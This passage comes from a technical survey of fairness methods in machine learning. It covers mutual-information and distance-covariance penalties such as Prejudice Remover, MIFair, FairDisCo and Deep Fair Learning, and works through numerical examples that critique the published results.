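The guarantee needs an upper bound on the true information, but an estimate from data can fall below the true value. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, found that FCRL's estimate of I(Z; G) tends to be too low because C is too high. They attribute this to using the same people in both the numerator and the denominator of C. Overfitting seems a more likely cause, because with fixed scores and fresh data the reuse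 leaves the bound valid on average. A network that has memorized which representation goes with which training record will do better in the lineup than the information in Z justifies.

Luo and colleagues also trained FCRL and other methods on 20 random training sets for each of several limits on the parity gap. They chose settings that met the limit on validation data, but FCRL often exceeded it on test data, and did so more often when the new classifier's task was to predict the group. These failures do not contradict the theorem, because the researchers tuned the observed gap, not the true mutual information.

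The theorem's limit is cautious even when applied to the true mutual information. In one of Gupta's plots for Adult, representations with about 0.035 nats had a parity gap of about 0.15, while the published theorem requires 0.0025 nats to guarantee that gap. Luo and colleagues somewhat overstate the problem when they conclude that the theorem is far too strict in practice. Correcting the factor of two in the proof raises the limit to 0.010 nats. The gap of 0.15 was also measured for classifiers that predict income, and for a classifier built to discriminate, the corrected bound allows a gap of up to 0.28 at 0.035 nats.

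Researchers still use this idea. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) studies how useful a representation can be under a cap on its information about the group. Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026), in *FairEnc*, penalize that information in a model that detects glaucoma from eye scans. They reject contrastive estimates of I(Z; G) because these are lower bounds, and reducing a lower bound need not reduce the true value. Instead, they describe each scan by its similarity to 64 learned vectors and compute the mutual information from those similarities. But the similarities are computed from Z, so apart from sampling error, this estimate is also a lower bound on I(Z; G). Their method gave an average parity gap of 5.1 percentage points, against 8.2 for CLUB, an estimator designed as an upper bound. The difference may be due to chance, since each method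 was run only three times and CLUB's results had a standard deviation of 4.0.

### Guarantees without mutual information

Luo and colleagues replace the information limit with a statistical test. They train an encoder, then a separate adversary that predicts the group from Z. They then use data from held-out people to compute a confidence bound on the adversary's parity gap. If the bound exceeds the chosen limit, the method returns no representation. On three data sets, the method kept the gap within the limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended. But the proof assumes that the trained adversary is the best possible one. If it isn't, a stronger adversary could find a larger gap.

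Jovanović and colleagues avoid that assumption by restricting Z to a limited number of values. Their encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same vector. They count the members of each group in each cell and use the counts to compute an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the TV between the groups' distributions of Z. No classifier that uses only Z can have a larger gap.

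On the Health data, one of these representations had a limit of 0.39 on the gap. A classifier trained on it was 79.3% accurate with a gap of 0.26. The researchers then trained 24 others, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below 0.39. The representations lose some detail, which lowered the best achievable accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points on the main data sets. Jovanović and colleagues also computed limits for a task with four income bands and three racial groups. They had to repeat the calculation for each pair of groups but not for each class.

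## Penalizing mutual information in the predictions: from Prejudice Remover to MIFair

A developer who needs only one classifier can leave its representation alone and limit the information in its predictions instead. That information is much easier to estimate. A representation can differ for every person, but a prediction takes one of K values, so a few averages are enough to compute I(Ŷ; G). The usual method adds the estimate to the training loss as a regularizer, a term that penalizes dependence on the group:

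loss = prediction error + η · I(Ŷ; G).

The weight η sets the strength of the penalty.

### Early versions

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) proposed this penalty for yes/no classifiers in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*. Their example shows why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough. In their sample of 16,281 Adult records, about 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, a gap of 0.19. A naive Bayes classifier widened the gap to 0.34 in its predictions. Removing sex from the inputs only reduced it to 0.28, because other features carry much of the same information.

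Adding the penalty to logistic regression narrowed the gap from 0.19 to 0.05 at η = 15, while accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.1%. At η = 30 the gap was 0.01, but accuracy was 76.9%, hardly better than the roughly 76% from predicting a low income for everyone. An older method that modifies naive Bayes did better, with almost no gap and 81.3% accuracy.

Kamishima and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with two features. The second was a copy of the first, shifted up by 1 in one group and down by 1 in the other. At η = 150, the weight on the shifted copy was almost as large as the weight on the original, with the opposite sign, and a separate constant for each group canceled the shift. The model therefore used group membership to give both groups nearly the same rule. This contradicts their conclusion that the penalty makes the model ignore features that depend on the group. Above η = 200,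 the results became unstable because the loss then has many local minima.

Monnier and colleagues credit Jaewoong Cho, Gyeongjo Hwang and Changho Suh with extending the penalty to equalized odds in 2020. That version estimates the information with an adversary that guesses the group from the prediction. *FR-Train* contains a proof that the best possible adversary's score equals the mutual information. In a second 2020 paper, *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, Cho, Hwang and Suh replaced the adversary with a smoothed estimate of fairness gaps that gradient methods can reduce directly. According to *Fair classification using mutual information and kernel density estimation*, a thesis covering both approaches, training is more stable with the second.

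Kang and colleagues applied an information penalty to several sensitive attributes at once, again using a trained model to estimate the information. For gender and race together on Adult, the average parity gap fell only from 0.083 to 0.082. On the COMPAS criminal justice data, it fell from 0.234 to 0.231, while accuracy fell from 97% to 88%. The method worked better on Dutch census data, where the gap for gender and marital status fell from 0.172 to 0.128 and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. All three data sets have two classes.

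### The MIFair template

MIFair, which Monnier and colleagues presented at an IEEE conference in Granada in May 2026, keeps the penalty but lets the developer choose what the group should be independent of. The general measure is

I(A; B),

where A is the combination of a person's sensitive attributes and B is a "benefit" computed from the predicted class and, if needed, the true class. Each fairness condition corresponds to a choice of B.

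The earlier lender example shows how much the choice matters. The lender is right 70% of the time in every tier, but when it misjudges applicants who merit a small or standard loan, it places those in group A too low and those in group B too high. The table assumes the two groups are the same size.

| Condition | Choice of B | Information for this lender, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The predicted class | 0.012 |
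| Equal opportunity | The predicted class, among people with one chosen true class | 0.208 for small or standard, 0 for refused or premium |
| Equalized odds | As above for every true class, added up with chosen weights | 0.104 if the weights are the class frequencies |
| Equal accuracy | Whether the prediction is correct | 0 |

Equal accuracy misses the problem because B no longer distinguishes between kinds of mistake. Equal opportunity finds it only if the developer picks the right class. This version is also stricter than Putzel and Lee's condition of the same name. It compares a whole row of the confusion matrix, while theirs compares only the rate of correct predictions in each row.

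Monnier and colleagues define a fifth measure, predictive equality, as the counterpart of equal opportunity for people whose true class is negative. They state these measures mainly for yes/no tasks. For tasks with more classes, they suggest either focusing on one class or comparing the full distribution. The table compares the full distribution, since focusing on one class would bring back the problems of one-versus-rest audits.

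Kang and colleagues point out that when A combines attributes such as sex and race, predictions that are independent of A are also independent of each attribute alone. The reverse does not hold. A lender can refuse men and women at the same rate overall, and likewise two racial groups, while refusing women more often in one racial group and men more often in the other.

### Estimating the penalty from a batch

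Neural networks train on small random batches of data, and MIFair computes its penalty anew for each batch. For demographic parity the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on everyone in the batch to get each person's probability for every class.
2. For each subgroup and class, add up the members' probabilities for that class and divide by the batch size. If 30 of 100 people are in A and their average probability of a small loan is 0.4, the joint probability of "A and small loan" is 0.12.
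3. Compute each subgroup's share of the batch and the average probability of each class over the whole batch.
4. Put these numbers into the formula for mutual information, multiply by η and add the result to the loss.

The method uses probabilities because final decisions don't provide a useful gradient. Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues, in *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation*, attribute this to the threshold that turns a probability into a decision. Most small changes to the model leave every decision the same, but occasionally one abruptly flips a decision. The drawback of using probabilities is that the penalty equalizes their averages across groups, and these can match even when the decisions do not.

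For demographic parity, MIFair's formula is the same as Prejudice Remover's apart from a constant factor and the use of batches, although Monnier and colleagues write that they approximate the information differently from Kamishima and colleagues. Both formulas compare the average predicted probabilities in each group with the overall average. The new parts of MIFair are the other choices of B, the combined attributes, and the tests with neural networks and a third class.

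Every batch needs members of every subgroup. If a subgroup is missing, the penalty doesn't cover it. If it has only one member, that person's probabilities count as the subgroup's average, and the penalty pulls them toward the overall average for no good reason. The smallest subgroup in the Adult experiments makes up 2% of the people, so a random batch of 128 would contain two or three of its members on average and none about 8% of the time. Small batches also make the estimated mutual information too high on average.

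Monnier and colleagues avoided the difficulty on Adult by using all 33,916 training records as a single batch, so the smallest subgroup had about 680 members. This works for a small network on tabular data, but memory limits usually rule it out for large models. The Adult results therefore do not show how the penalty behaves with small batches.

### Experiments on Adult and CelebA

In the Adult experiments, Monnier and colleagues combined sex, race (white or non-white) and relationship status (in a family or not) into eight subgroups. The task was the usual yes/no income prediction. They trained a small neural network with each of three penalties, for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy, and averaged the results over five runs.

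Each of the three penalties sharply reduced the measure it targets as η increased. For demographic parity, an η of about 0.16 brought the gap between every pair of subgroups below 0.2. Equal opportunity needed an η of about 13. Its penalty uses only the high earners, who make up a quarter of the data, and it worked least well for the non-white subgroups. Gaps in accuracy were below 0.2 without any penalty.

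A limit of 0.2 is lenient. Kamishima and colleagues' unpenalized logistic regression would have met it, with a gap of 0.19 between men and women.

Training for equal accuracy improved demographic parity only slightly and made some equal opportunity gaps worse. This is possible because a model can offset more mistakes on a subgroup's high earners with fewer mistakes on its low earners, which keeps the subgroup's accuracy the same.

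The second data set, CelebA, contains 202,600 photographs of celebrities, divided into four subgroups by whether the person was labeled male or female and "chubby" or not. In one task the network predicted whether the person was smiling. In the other, the only multiclass test, it predicted whether their hair was blond, brown or black. Monnier and colleagues used only the demographic parity penalty on CelebA. In the hair task, the strongest penalty cut I(A; Ŷ) by 96%, and accuracy fell by at most 9.1%.

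The 96% reduction would look smaller if it were measured in gaps between groups, because mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the gap when gaps are small. If all the gaps shrank in proportion, a 96% cut in mutual information would leave them at about a fifth of their original size. That is still a large improvement, but Monnier and colleagues do not report gaps by hair color, so it is unclear which classes or subgroups benefited.

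The smallest subgroup may have benefited least. CelebA has hundreds of times as many women without the "chubby" label as with it, so a random sample of 8,000 images, the number used in each training pass, would include fewer than 40 women with the label. Mutual information weights each subgroup by its size, so correcting predictions for so few people would do little to reduce the penalty.

Mutual information can be low even when a small subgroup is treated very differently. If a lender approves nobody in a subgroup that makes up 2% of applicants, but 20% of other applicants, the mutual information is only 0.0044 nats. This is a serious weakness in a method meant for intersectional groups, which become smaller with every attribute added. A developer can address this by giving every subgroup equal weight in the penalty or by checking the largest gap separately.

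### The comparison with density estimation

Monnier and colleagues compared MIFair with the density-estimation method of Cho and colleagues, again on Adult's yes/no task but with 20 subgroups based on sex and race. The second method penalizes the sum of the subgroups' gaps from the overall approval rate:

DDP = Σₐ |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1)|.

DDP gives every subgroup the same weight, whatever its size. The table gives penalty strength as a fraction of each method's own maximum η, so the two methods' settings within the same row are not equivalent.

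| Penalty strength | Accuracy: MIFair | Accuracy: density estimation | DDP: MIFair | DDP: density estimation | MI: MIFair | MI: density estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.0283 | 0.0283 |
| 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.760 | 0.610 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.827 | 0.676 | 0.541 | 0.086 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 0.788 | 0.602 | 0.191 | 0.081 | 0.0045 | 0.0054 |

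In the printed results, each method does better than the other on the measure it was trained to reduce, and MIFair is more accurate. Monnier and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture bias differently. They had warned that judging both methods by one measure would favor the method built around it.

The second row cannot be right, however. If p is the overall approval rate, the mutual information of a yes/no decision can be no larger than

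DDP² / (4p(1 − p)).

With a DDP of 0.021 and an approval rate of 20%, the mutual information can be at most about 0.0007 nats. At any approval rate, the same DDP limits it to about 0.008 nats. The reported value of 0.32 is therefore at least 40 times too high. A missing factor of 10⁻³ could explain the error, since 0.00032 nats would be possible.

This error changes the result of the comparison. The correct value must be below the 0.029 reported for MIFair in the same row, so density estimation does better on both measures there. The MIFair value also looks odd, because a penalty at half strength halved the DDP but left the mutual information, which it was supposed to reduce, slightly higher than with no penalty. In the third row, the density-estimation value of 0.035 is slightly above the maximum possible with a DDP of 0.086 at any approval rate, about 0.033 nats, although averaging over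 very different runs might account for that.

About 75% of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is 75% accurate and scores a perfect zero on both fairness measures. Density estimation was less accurate than that at its two stronger settings, which suggests poor tuning or a fault in training. It is more useful to compare MIFair's strongest setting with density estimation at half strength. MIFair is more accurate in that comparison (78.8% against 76.0%) but has a worse DDP (0.191 against 0.021).

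*Beyond base metric* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that developers should justify how they combine subgroup gaps into one score. In the example of the lender who approves nobody in a small subgroup, DDP counts the gap of almost 0.20 in full, while mutual information multiplies the subgroup's contribution by 0.02.

### Scores for different conditions

In one version of the MIFair paper, Monnier and colleagues present the measure as a common scale for fairness conditions. Without a penalty, the Adult model scored 0.0037 for demographic parity, 0.0029 for equal opportunity and 0.0019 for equal accuracy. They infer that the model was less biased in its accuracy than in its rates of positive predictions. They also state in a footnote that raw values for different conditions are not, in general, directly comparable. They kept the footnote in the conference version, but not the comparison.

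The footnote is correct. The mutual information between A and B cannot exceed the entropy of B, which varies with the condition. Suppose the model predicts a high income for 20% of people, identifies 60% of the true high earners and has 85% accuracy. The ceilings are 0.50 nats for demographic parity, 0.67 for equal opportunity and 0.42 for equal accuracy. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 0.0074, 0.0043 and 0.0045, so equal accuracy moves from below equal opportunity to slightly above it.

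The footnote suggests this division as a remedy, and Kamishima and colleagues had similarly divided by the geometric mean of the entropies of the prediction and the group. But normalizing creates a new problem when a classifier rarely uses some classes. The four-tier lender with a total variation of 0.20 has an MI of 0.022 nats and a ceiling of 1.35, so its normalized score is 0.016. The lender that refuses everyone except 2% of group A has a total variation of only 0.02, but its ceiling is so low (0.056 nats) that its normalized score is 0.125, which makes it look almost eight times worse than the first lender.

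The starting value for demographic parity in the main experiment is puzzlingly low. It was 0.0037 for sex, race and relationship status, while the comparison with density estimation started at 0.0283 for sex and race alone. Adding an attribute cannot reduce the information. The main experiment used broader racial categories, but sex alone should contribute more than 0.0037. A gap of 0.19 between men and women, as in Kamishima and colleagues' logistic regression, corresponds to more than 0.02 nats. Stronger regularization of the network or a different scaling of the measure might explain the low value. A constant scaling factor would not affect percentage reductions, but it would change the effect of a given η, so a developer would need to check the recommended settings before using them.

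### Equalized odds with more than two classes

Monnier and colleagues defined a penalty for equalized odds but did not test it, even for yes/no tasks. Xu tested one that uses almost the same estimate. For each true class in a batch, Xu's method averages the predicted probabilities within each group, measures how far each group's average diverges from the average for the whole class, and combines these divergences according to group and class sizes. This estimates I(Ŷ; G | Y) for any number of classes.

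Xu also divides the prediction error and the penalty by the size of their respective gradients, so that neither dominates just because of its scale. A weight γ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between them, which avoids the search over several powers of ten that MIFair's η required.

On Adult, COMPAS, a bank marketing data set and CelebA, Xu's penalty gave smoother and more stable trade-offs than most of seven other methods, including *FR-Train* and *INFOFAIR*. How much fairness reduced performance varied widely. On Adult, the classifier stayed accurate even with almost no violation of equalized odds. On the bank data, eliminating the violation entirely made the predictions nearly useless, but allowing a tiny violation restored most of their usefulness.

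All four of Xu's tasks have yes/no targets, so neither Xu nor Monnier and colleagues trained a classifier with three or more classes for equalized odds. The formula extends easily to more classes, but the batches may be too small. Four true classes and eight subgroups make 32 combinations, and each batch needs several people in every combination. If a subgroup makes up 2% of the population and a tenth of its members belong to a given class, a batch of 1,000 will contain an average of two people from that combination.

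## Penalizing distance correlation

Mutual information compares probabilities, so a developer who penalizes it must either count a small number of outcomes or estimate densities. Distance correlation compares pairs of people instead. If predictions are independent of the group, two people from different groups get predictions that are as far apart, on average, as those of two people from the same group. A developer can check this by measuring distances, whether the prediction is a class, a list of probabilities or a vector.

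### From distances to a correlation

The calculation has four steps.

1. For every pair of people, measure the distance between their predictions and the distance between their groups. The group distance is 0 for members of the same group and 1 otherwise.
2. Center both sets of distances. From the distance between persons i and j, subtract i's average distance to everyone and j's average distance to everyone, then add the overall average.
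3. Multiply the two centered distances for each pair and average the products. The result is the squared distance covariance, dCov²(G, Ŷ).
4. Divide by √(dCov²(G, G) · dCov²(Ŷ, Ŷ)) and take the square root. The result is the distance correlation, which lies between 0 and 1.

Papers differ in whether they take the final square root when computing distance correlation. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024), in *Distance Covariance, Independence, and Pairwise Differences*, leave it out, so their distance correlations are the squares of the usual ones.

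They also show why the centering matters. One of their examples, read as loan decisions, has 15 applicants in one group, of whom the lender approves 5, and 25 in the other, of whom it approves 11. The approval rates are 33% and 44%, yet the covariance of the uncentered distances is exactly zero. With centering, dCov² is 0.0025. (The article prints 0.025.)

Székely and colleagues, who introduced distance covariance in 2007, proved that it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. They rewrote dCov² as an integral of the squared difference between two characteristic functions, one for the joint distribution and one for the distribution the variables would have if they were independent. The integrand is never negative, and a characteristic function determines its distribution, so the integral is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The result depends on the choice of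 distance. *Distance covariance in metric spaces* (2011) proves that zero identifies independence exactly when the distance has a property called strong negative type. Straight-line distance has this property, and so does a distance that places a finite number of classes equally far apart.

### The four-tier lender

The simplest distance between loan tiers is 0 for the same tier and 1 for any two different tiers. With this choice, dCov² becomes a sum over the cells of a table:

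dCov²(G, Ŷ) = Σ [P(g, k) − P(g)P(k)]²,

where the sum runs over all groups g and classes k. Zhang (2024), in *On the properties of distance covariance for categorical data*, uses this formula for tables of any size. It takes three steps to derive.

1. Let uₖ be 1 − P(k) for an applicant in tier k and −P(k) for anyone else. Centering turns the distance between the tiers of applicants i and j into −Σₖ uₖ(i)uₖ(j).
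2. Define v_g in the same way for groups, which makes the centered group distance −Σ v_g(i)v_g(j).
3. Multiply the two sums and average over independently drawn pairs of applicants. Each term becomes the square of the average of uₖv_g for a single applicant, and that average is P(g, k) − P(g)P(k).

When the lender's two groups are equally large, refused members of A make up 20% of all applicants. Under independence they would make up 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5%, a difference of 0.025. All eight cells differ from their values under independence by this amount, so dCov² = 8 × 0.025² = 0.005. The same formula gives 0.25 for the group paired with itself and 0.188 for the tier paired with itself. Dividing 0.005 by √(0.25 × 0.188) gives 0.023. The distance correlation is the square root of this, about 0.15.

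Two applicants from different groups get different tiers 74% of the time, compared with 72% for two applicants from the same group. For equally large groups, dCov² is a quarter of that difference, or 0.005.

With two groups, the formula simplifies to dCov² = 2π_A²π_B² Σ Dₖ², where π_A and π_B are the groups' shares and Dₖ is the gap in tier k. The same gaps therefore produce a much smaller dCov² when one group is small. If B made up a tenth of the applicants, the same rates would give a dCov² of 0.00065, almost eight times lower. The distance correlation would fall less, to 0.09, because step 4 partly corrects for group size. Most of the methods below nevertheless penalize the covariance.

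Zhang compares dCov² with the chi-squared statistic, which divides each squared difference by the rate expected under independence and becomes unstable when that rate is tiny. dCov² omits the division, so it is much less sensitive to rare classes. But if a lender gives premium loans to 2% of A and nobody in B, that gap of 0.02 adds only a twenty-fifth as much to dCov² as a gap of 0.10 would.

Distances can also reflect the order of the tiers. If the lender numbers them 1 to 4 and uses the difference between the numbers, dCov² rises to 0.015. Suppose the gaps alternated instead, with A getting more refusals and standard loans and B more small and premium loans. The numbered distances would then give 0.005, since neither group does consistently better. Equal distances give 0.005 in both cases. Numbered distances are an attractive option for ordered outcomes, although none of the fairness methods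 below uses them.

### Hiding the group in a representation

In 2022, Guo and colleagues and a second team led by Ji Liu used distance covariance to train representations that reveal little about the group. *Bridging Fairness Gaps* (Huang and Liu, 2024) describes Guo's method as estimating distance covariance from the sample and linking it to graph regularization, which penalizes distances between connected points in a network. The link is clear with two groups, where the penalty is a weighted sum of the distances between people's representations, with positive weights for pairs from different groups and negative weights for pairs from the same group. Training therefore moves representations from different groups closer together and those from the same group further apart. The method needs no adversary or density estimate, because the distances are between vectors the encoder has already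 produced.

Huang and Liu reran Guo's method on photographs of faces. On CelebA, where the task was to predict the label "attractive", the parity gap between men and women fell from 39.7 to 26.2 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 82.2% to 70.7%. On UTKFace, where the task was to predict one of two age classes, the gap between the sexes fell from 18.9 points to 1.2, with an accuracy of 58.5%. About 59% of the test images belong to the larger age class, so a classifier that always predicted that class would have been about as accurate, with no gap. Huang and Liu have a competing method, and better tuning might have improved the results for Guo's.

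Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning*, called their method FairDisCo. It penalizes

V² = Σ_g ∫ [p(z, g) − p(z)P(g)]² dz,

which is the cell formula with an integral over representations z in place of the sum over classes. Liu and colleagues call V² distance covariance, but for continuous vectors it differs from the quantity built on pairwise distances, because it compares densities directly.

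FairDisCo can compute these densities because its encoder, like Gupta and colleagues', gives each person a normal distribution. A group's density is the average of its members' distributions, and the squared difference between two of these averages has an exact formula. The formula adds up the overlap between the distributions of people in the same group and subtracts the overlap between groups. The computation per batch grows with the number of groups, the length of the vector and the square of the batch size. The formula requires only that the encoder's own noise is normal, which is true by design. This answers Huang and Liu's objection that real data may not be normally distributed.

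Liu and colleagues also argue that V² bounds maximal correlation more tightly than mutual information does. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation obtainable by applying one function, f, to the representation and another, h, to the group. They prove three inequalities:

- I(Z; G) ≥ Cov(f, h)² / (2 · max|f|² · max|h|²).
- V² is at least Cov(f, h)² divided by a measure of the size of f and h that integrates over the whole space.
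- I(Z; G) ≥ 0.307 · V²/τ, where τ is an upper limit on the densities.

These results do not support the claim. The first two inequalities use different measures of the size of f, so they cannot be ranked. For example, a classifier that approves everyone whose representation falls in one half of the space has a maximum value of 1 but an infinite integral, so the bound from V² is useless while the bound from mutual information still works. The third inequality puts V² below mutual information only when τ is at most 0.307. In Liu and colleagues' plots for the Health data, V² reached about 2.7 while the estimated mutual information stayed around 0.15.

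Both bounds also limit covariance, which can be low even when correlation is high. For the lender who refuses everyone except 2% of group A, the maximal correlation between group and decision is 0.10. Its square, 0.010, is more than the mutual information of 0.007 nats and far more than the dCov² of 0.0001.

V² also depends on the scale of the vectors. FairDisCo's vectors had eight coordinates in the main tests, so doubling every coordinate would divide V² by 2⁸ = 256 without hiding anything about the group. A separate term in the loss limits this by keeping the representations close to a standard normal distribution.

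Liu and colleagues tested FairDisCo on two yes/no tasks by training random forests on the representations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On Adult, FairDisCo had a parity gap of 0.0064 and an AUC 14.9% higher than that of FFVAE, an adversarial method with a gap of 0.0110. FairDisCo's AUC was also 13.5% higher than that of CPF, a method based on mutual information, when both representations hid sex almost completely. On the Health data, the task was to predict hospital admission for patients above and below 75. Almost every method had a similar trade-off between AUC and parity, with gaps below 0.002, because admission had little to do with age group.

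### Comparing people with the same true class

For equalized odds, conditional distance covariance is a weighted average of the distance covariances computed among people in each true class. If every weight is positive, the average is zero only when the distance covariance is zero in every class.

Huang and Liu apply both versions to a classifier's predictions, using distance covariance for demographic parity and conditional distance covariance for equalized odds. The table shows their results in percentages and percentage points, with groups defined by gender.

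| Data | Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive" | None | 82.2 | 39.7 | 20.5 |
| CelebA, "attractive" | Distance covariance | 80.6 | 24.1 | 0.6 |
| CelebA, "attractive" | Conditional version | 80.3 | 24.4 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, age | None | 80.8 | 18.9 | 9.2 |
| UTKFace, age | Distance covariance | 81.4 | 12.1 | 0.8 |
| UTKFace, age | Conditional version | 80.8 | 11.5 | 0.7 |

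The conditional penalty nearly eliminated the equalized odds gap with little loss in performance. The other penalty, meant to produce demographic parity, fell far short of it and gave almost the same results as the conditional one. This may be partly because of how Huang and Liu set the penalty's weight. After each pass through the data, they increase the weight in proportion to the remaining penalty. The penalty is never negative, so the weight can only rise, and the final balance depends on the starting weight and when training stops.

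All of these tasks have two outcomes, and the conditional version would work less well with many more. For each person, Huang and Liu weight everyone else in the batch by a Gaussian function of the distance between their true labels, rather than splitting the batch by true class. A standard rule of thumb sets the Gaussian's width. With yes/no labels and a batch of 256, someone from the other class gets about 2% of the weight of someone from the same class. With 28 classes, each coded as a vector with a single 1, the rule gives a much larger width, which raises the figure to 20%. If the classes were equally common, the 27 other classes would together supply 84% of the weight, and the penalty would mostly measure demographic parity. Their convergence proof also doesn't cover class labels, because it assumes that the variable being conditioned on has a smooth density.

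(The published matrix formula for the conditional version adds three terms, E₁ + E₂ + E₃. By the paper's own definition it should be E₁ + E₂ − 2E₃, and without the correction the penalty would not vanish under independence.)

The penalties did not slow training much in these tests. On CelebA, training took 44 minutes and 38 seconds without a penalty, 45 minutes and 38 seconds with distance covariance, and 54 minutes and 59 seconds with the conditional version. Guo's method took over two hours. Huang and Liu's times show that conditional distance covariance is usable with batches of 256, although the matrix products in their method take about eight times as much work when the batch size doubles. *DISCO* (2025) describes earlier forms of conditional distance covariance as essentially unusable in deep learning, and it proposes a faster single-pass version, which it tests on six data sets.

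### How much each class should count

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, avoid the Gaussian weights by calculating distance covariance separately within each true class. They train an encoder and a classifier together, with the loss

prediction error + λ Σₖ wₖ dCov²(G, Z | Y = k) − μ dCov²(Y, Z).

The last term rewards representations that carry information about the true class. Halving every coordinate of Z halves the penalty dCov²(G, Z) without removing any information about G, and the classifier can compensate by doubling its coefficients. The reward shrinks too, so this rescaling has less benefit. Penalizing distance correlation instead would remove the benefit, since distance correlation does not depend on scale.

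The weight wₖ is proportional to the fourth power of ρₖ, the class's share of the population. Shi and colleagues call these weights "class-proportional", although they are far more unequal than the shares. The fourth power comes from the estimator, which corrects the upward bias of the simple sample formula by working with sets of four people. Each class's weight is its share of all the sets whose members belong to a single class. In a batch of 128 with classes of 116, 6 and 6 people, the largest class has about 7.2 million such sets and each small class has 15.

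Shi and colleagues prove a bound on the trained encoder's weighted average of dCov² over the classes. It includes the distance between the trained encoder and the best possible one, multiplied by a constant that depends on the weights:

C = Σₖ wₖ/ρₖ.

Suppose the classes make up 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 of the population. With equal weights, C = (1/0.90 + 1/0.05 + 1/0.05)/3 ≈ 13.7. With fourth-power weights, C ≈ 1.1. The guarantee looks much better only because each rare class has a weight of 0.0000095 and so barely affects the average. The distance covariance within class k can be as large as the average divided by wₖ. A second theorem limits the gap between groups in class k to a multiple of the square root of that quotient, provided the classifier's scores do not change too sharply with Z.

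Combining the two results gives a bound on the gap in class k that depends on the class's weight, wₖ. When the error in the encoder dominates, this bound is proportional to √(C/wₖ). The table adds a third option, weighting each class by its plain share.

| Weights | C | Weight of each rare class | √(C/w), common class | √(C/w), rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth power of share | 1.1 | 0.0000095 | 1.1 | 342 |
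| Share | 3.0 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Equal | 13.7 | 0.33 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Equal weights make the bound for a rare class about 53 times tighter than fourth-power weights do. Plain shares give a bound nearly as tight for the rare class and a much tighter one for the common class, so they look like a sensible default. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their weights protect rare classes poorly and say the choice should depend on which classes the guarantee is meant to protect. With equal weights, a third of the penalty would depend on the six people from a rare class in each batch, so its estimate would be very noisy.

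### Twenty-eight occupations

Shi and colleagues ran the only multiclass test among these methods. The task is to predict a person's occupation, out of 28, from a short biography in the BIOS data set without treating men and women differently. The table gives percentages and percentage points. The gap in correct rates is the root mean square, over the occupations, of the difference between the rates for men and women. The score gap compares the distributions of predicted probabilities for men and women and is related to demographic parity.

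| Method | Accuracy | Gap in correct rates | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 79.8 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| Deep Fair Learning | 77.9 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| CFair-EO (adversarial) | 78.4 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| Deep Fair Learning, new classifier on the same representation | 77.8 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| Deep Fair Learning, stronger penalty | 62.3 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Same penalty on the classifier's outputs instead | 64.8 | 5.1 | 7.8 |

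Deep Fair Learning cut the gap in correct rates by about 40% and lost two points of accuracy. An adversarial method did slightly better on all three measures, though the differences are within the variation between runs. When the researchers discarded the classifier and trained a new one without a penalty, most of the improvement in correct rates remained, but the score gap was slightly higher than with no penalty at all.

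Shi and colleagues conclude from a comparison at one setting that penalizing the representation preserves much more accuracy than penalizing the outputs (77.9% against 64.8%). But the output penalty also gave a much smaller gap in correct rates, so the two settings made different trade-offs. Deep Fair Learning with a stronger penalty is a better comparison. It was less accurate than the output penalty and had a larger gap in correct rates, though a smaller score gap. Penalizing the outputs may therefore be the better choice for a developer who needs only one classifier, cares most about correct rates and can accept a large loss of accuracy.

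None of these scores fully measures equalized odds, because they leave out the kinds of mistakes the classifier makes. The gap in correct rates also weights every occupation equally, while the penalty gives most weight to the most common ones. Some of the remaining nine points may come from rare occupations that the penalty barely affected, but Shi and colleagues do not report the gaps by occupation.

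They doubled the batch size from 128 to 256 for BIOS to include more of the occupations in each batch. A batch of 256 still averages only nine people per occupation. The estimator skips any class with fewer than four people, so an occupation that makes up 1% of the data would be left out of the penalty in about three quarters of the batches.

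## A total-variation loss for equalized odds: Laakom and colleagues

Developers compute all of these penalties on training data, so a model with a low penalty may still treat groups differently when it is applied to new people. When Putzel and Lee adjusted a classifier for cannabis use, the disparity fell to zero on the people they had fitted the adjustment to but was 0.16 on others. Laakom and colleagues, who presented their work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, call this gap fairness overfitting. They derive bounds on it for yes/no classifiers, then sketch an extension to four classes that uses total variation to measure departures from equalized odds.

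### Fairness overfitting

The fairness generalization error is the average disparity a model would show in a fresh sample, minus its disparity in the training sample. Laakom and colleagues point out that a model that is equally unfair in both samples scores zero, so a low value does not make a model fair.

For demographic parity, they define the disparity as

| Σ_A f(x) / (n_A + 2) − Σ_B f(x) / (n_B + 2) |,

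where f(x) is the model's prediction for a person, between 0 and 1, the sums run over the members of each group, and n_A and n_B are the group sizes. Adding 2 to each size avoids division by zero when a sample contains nobody from one group.

The main experiments trained neural networks on COMPAS to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. One network had no fairness penalty and three had one:

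- DiffDP penalizes the gap between the groups' average predictions.
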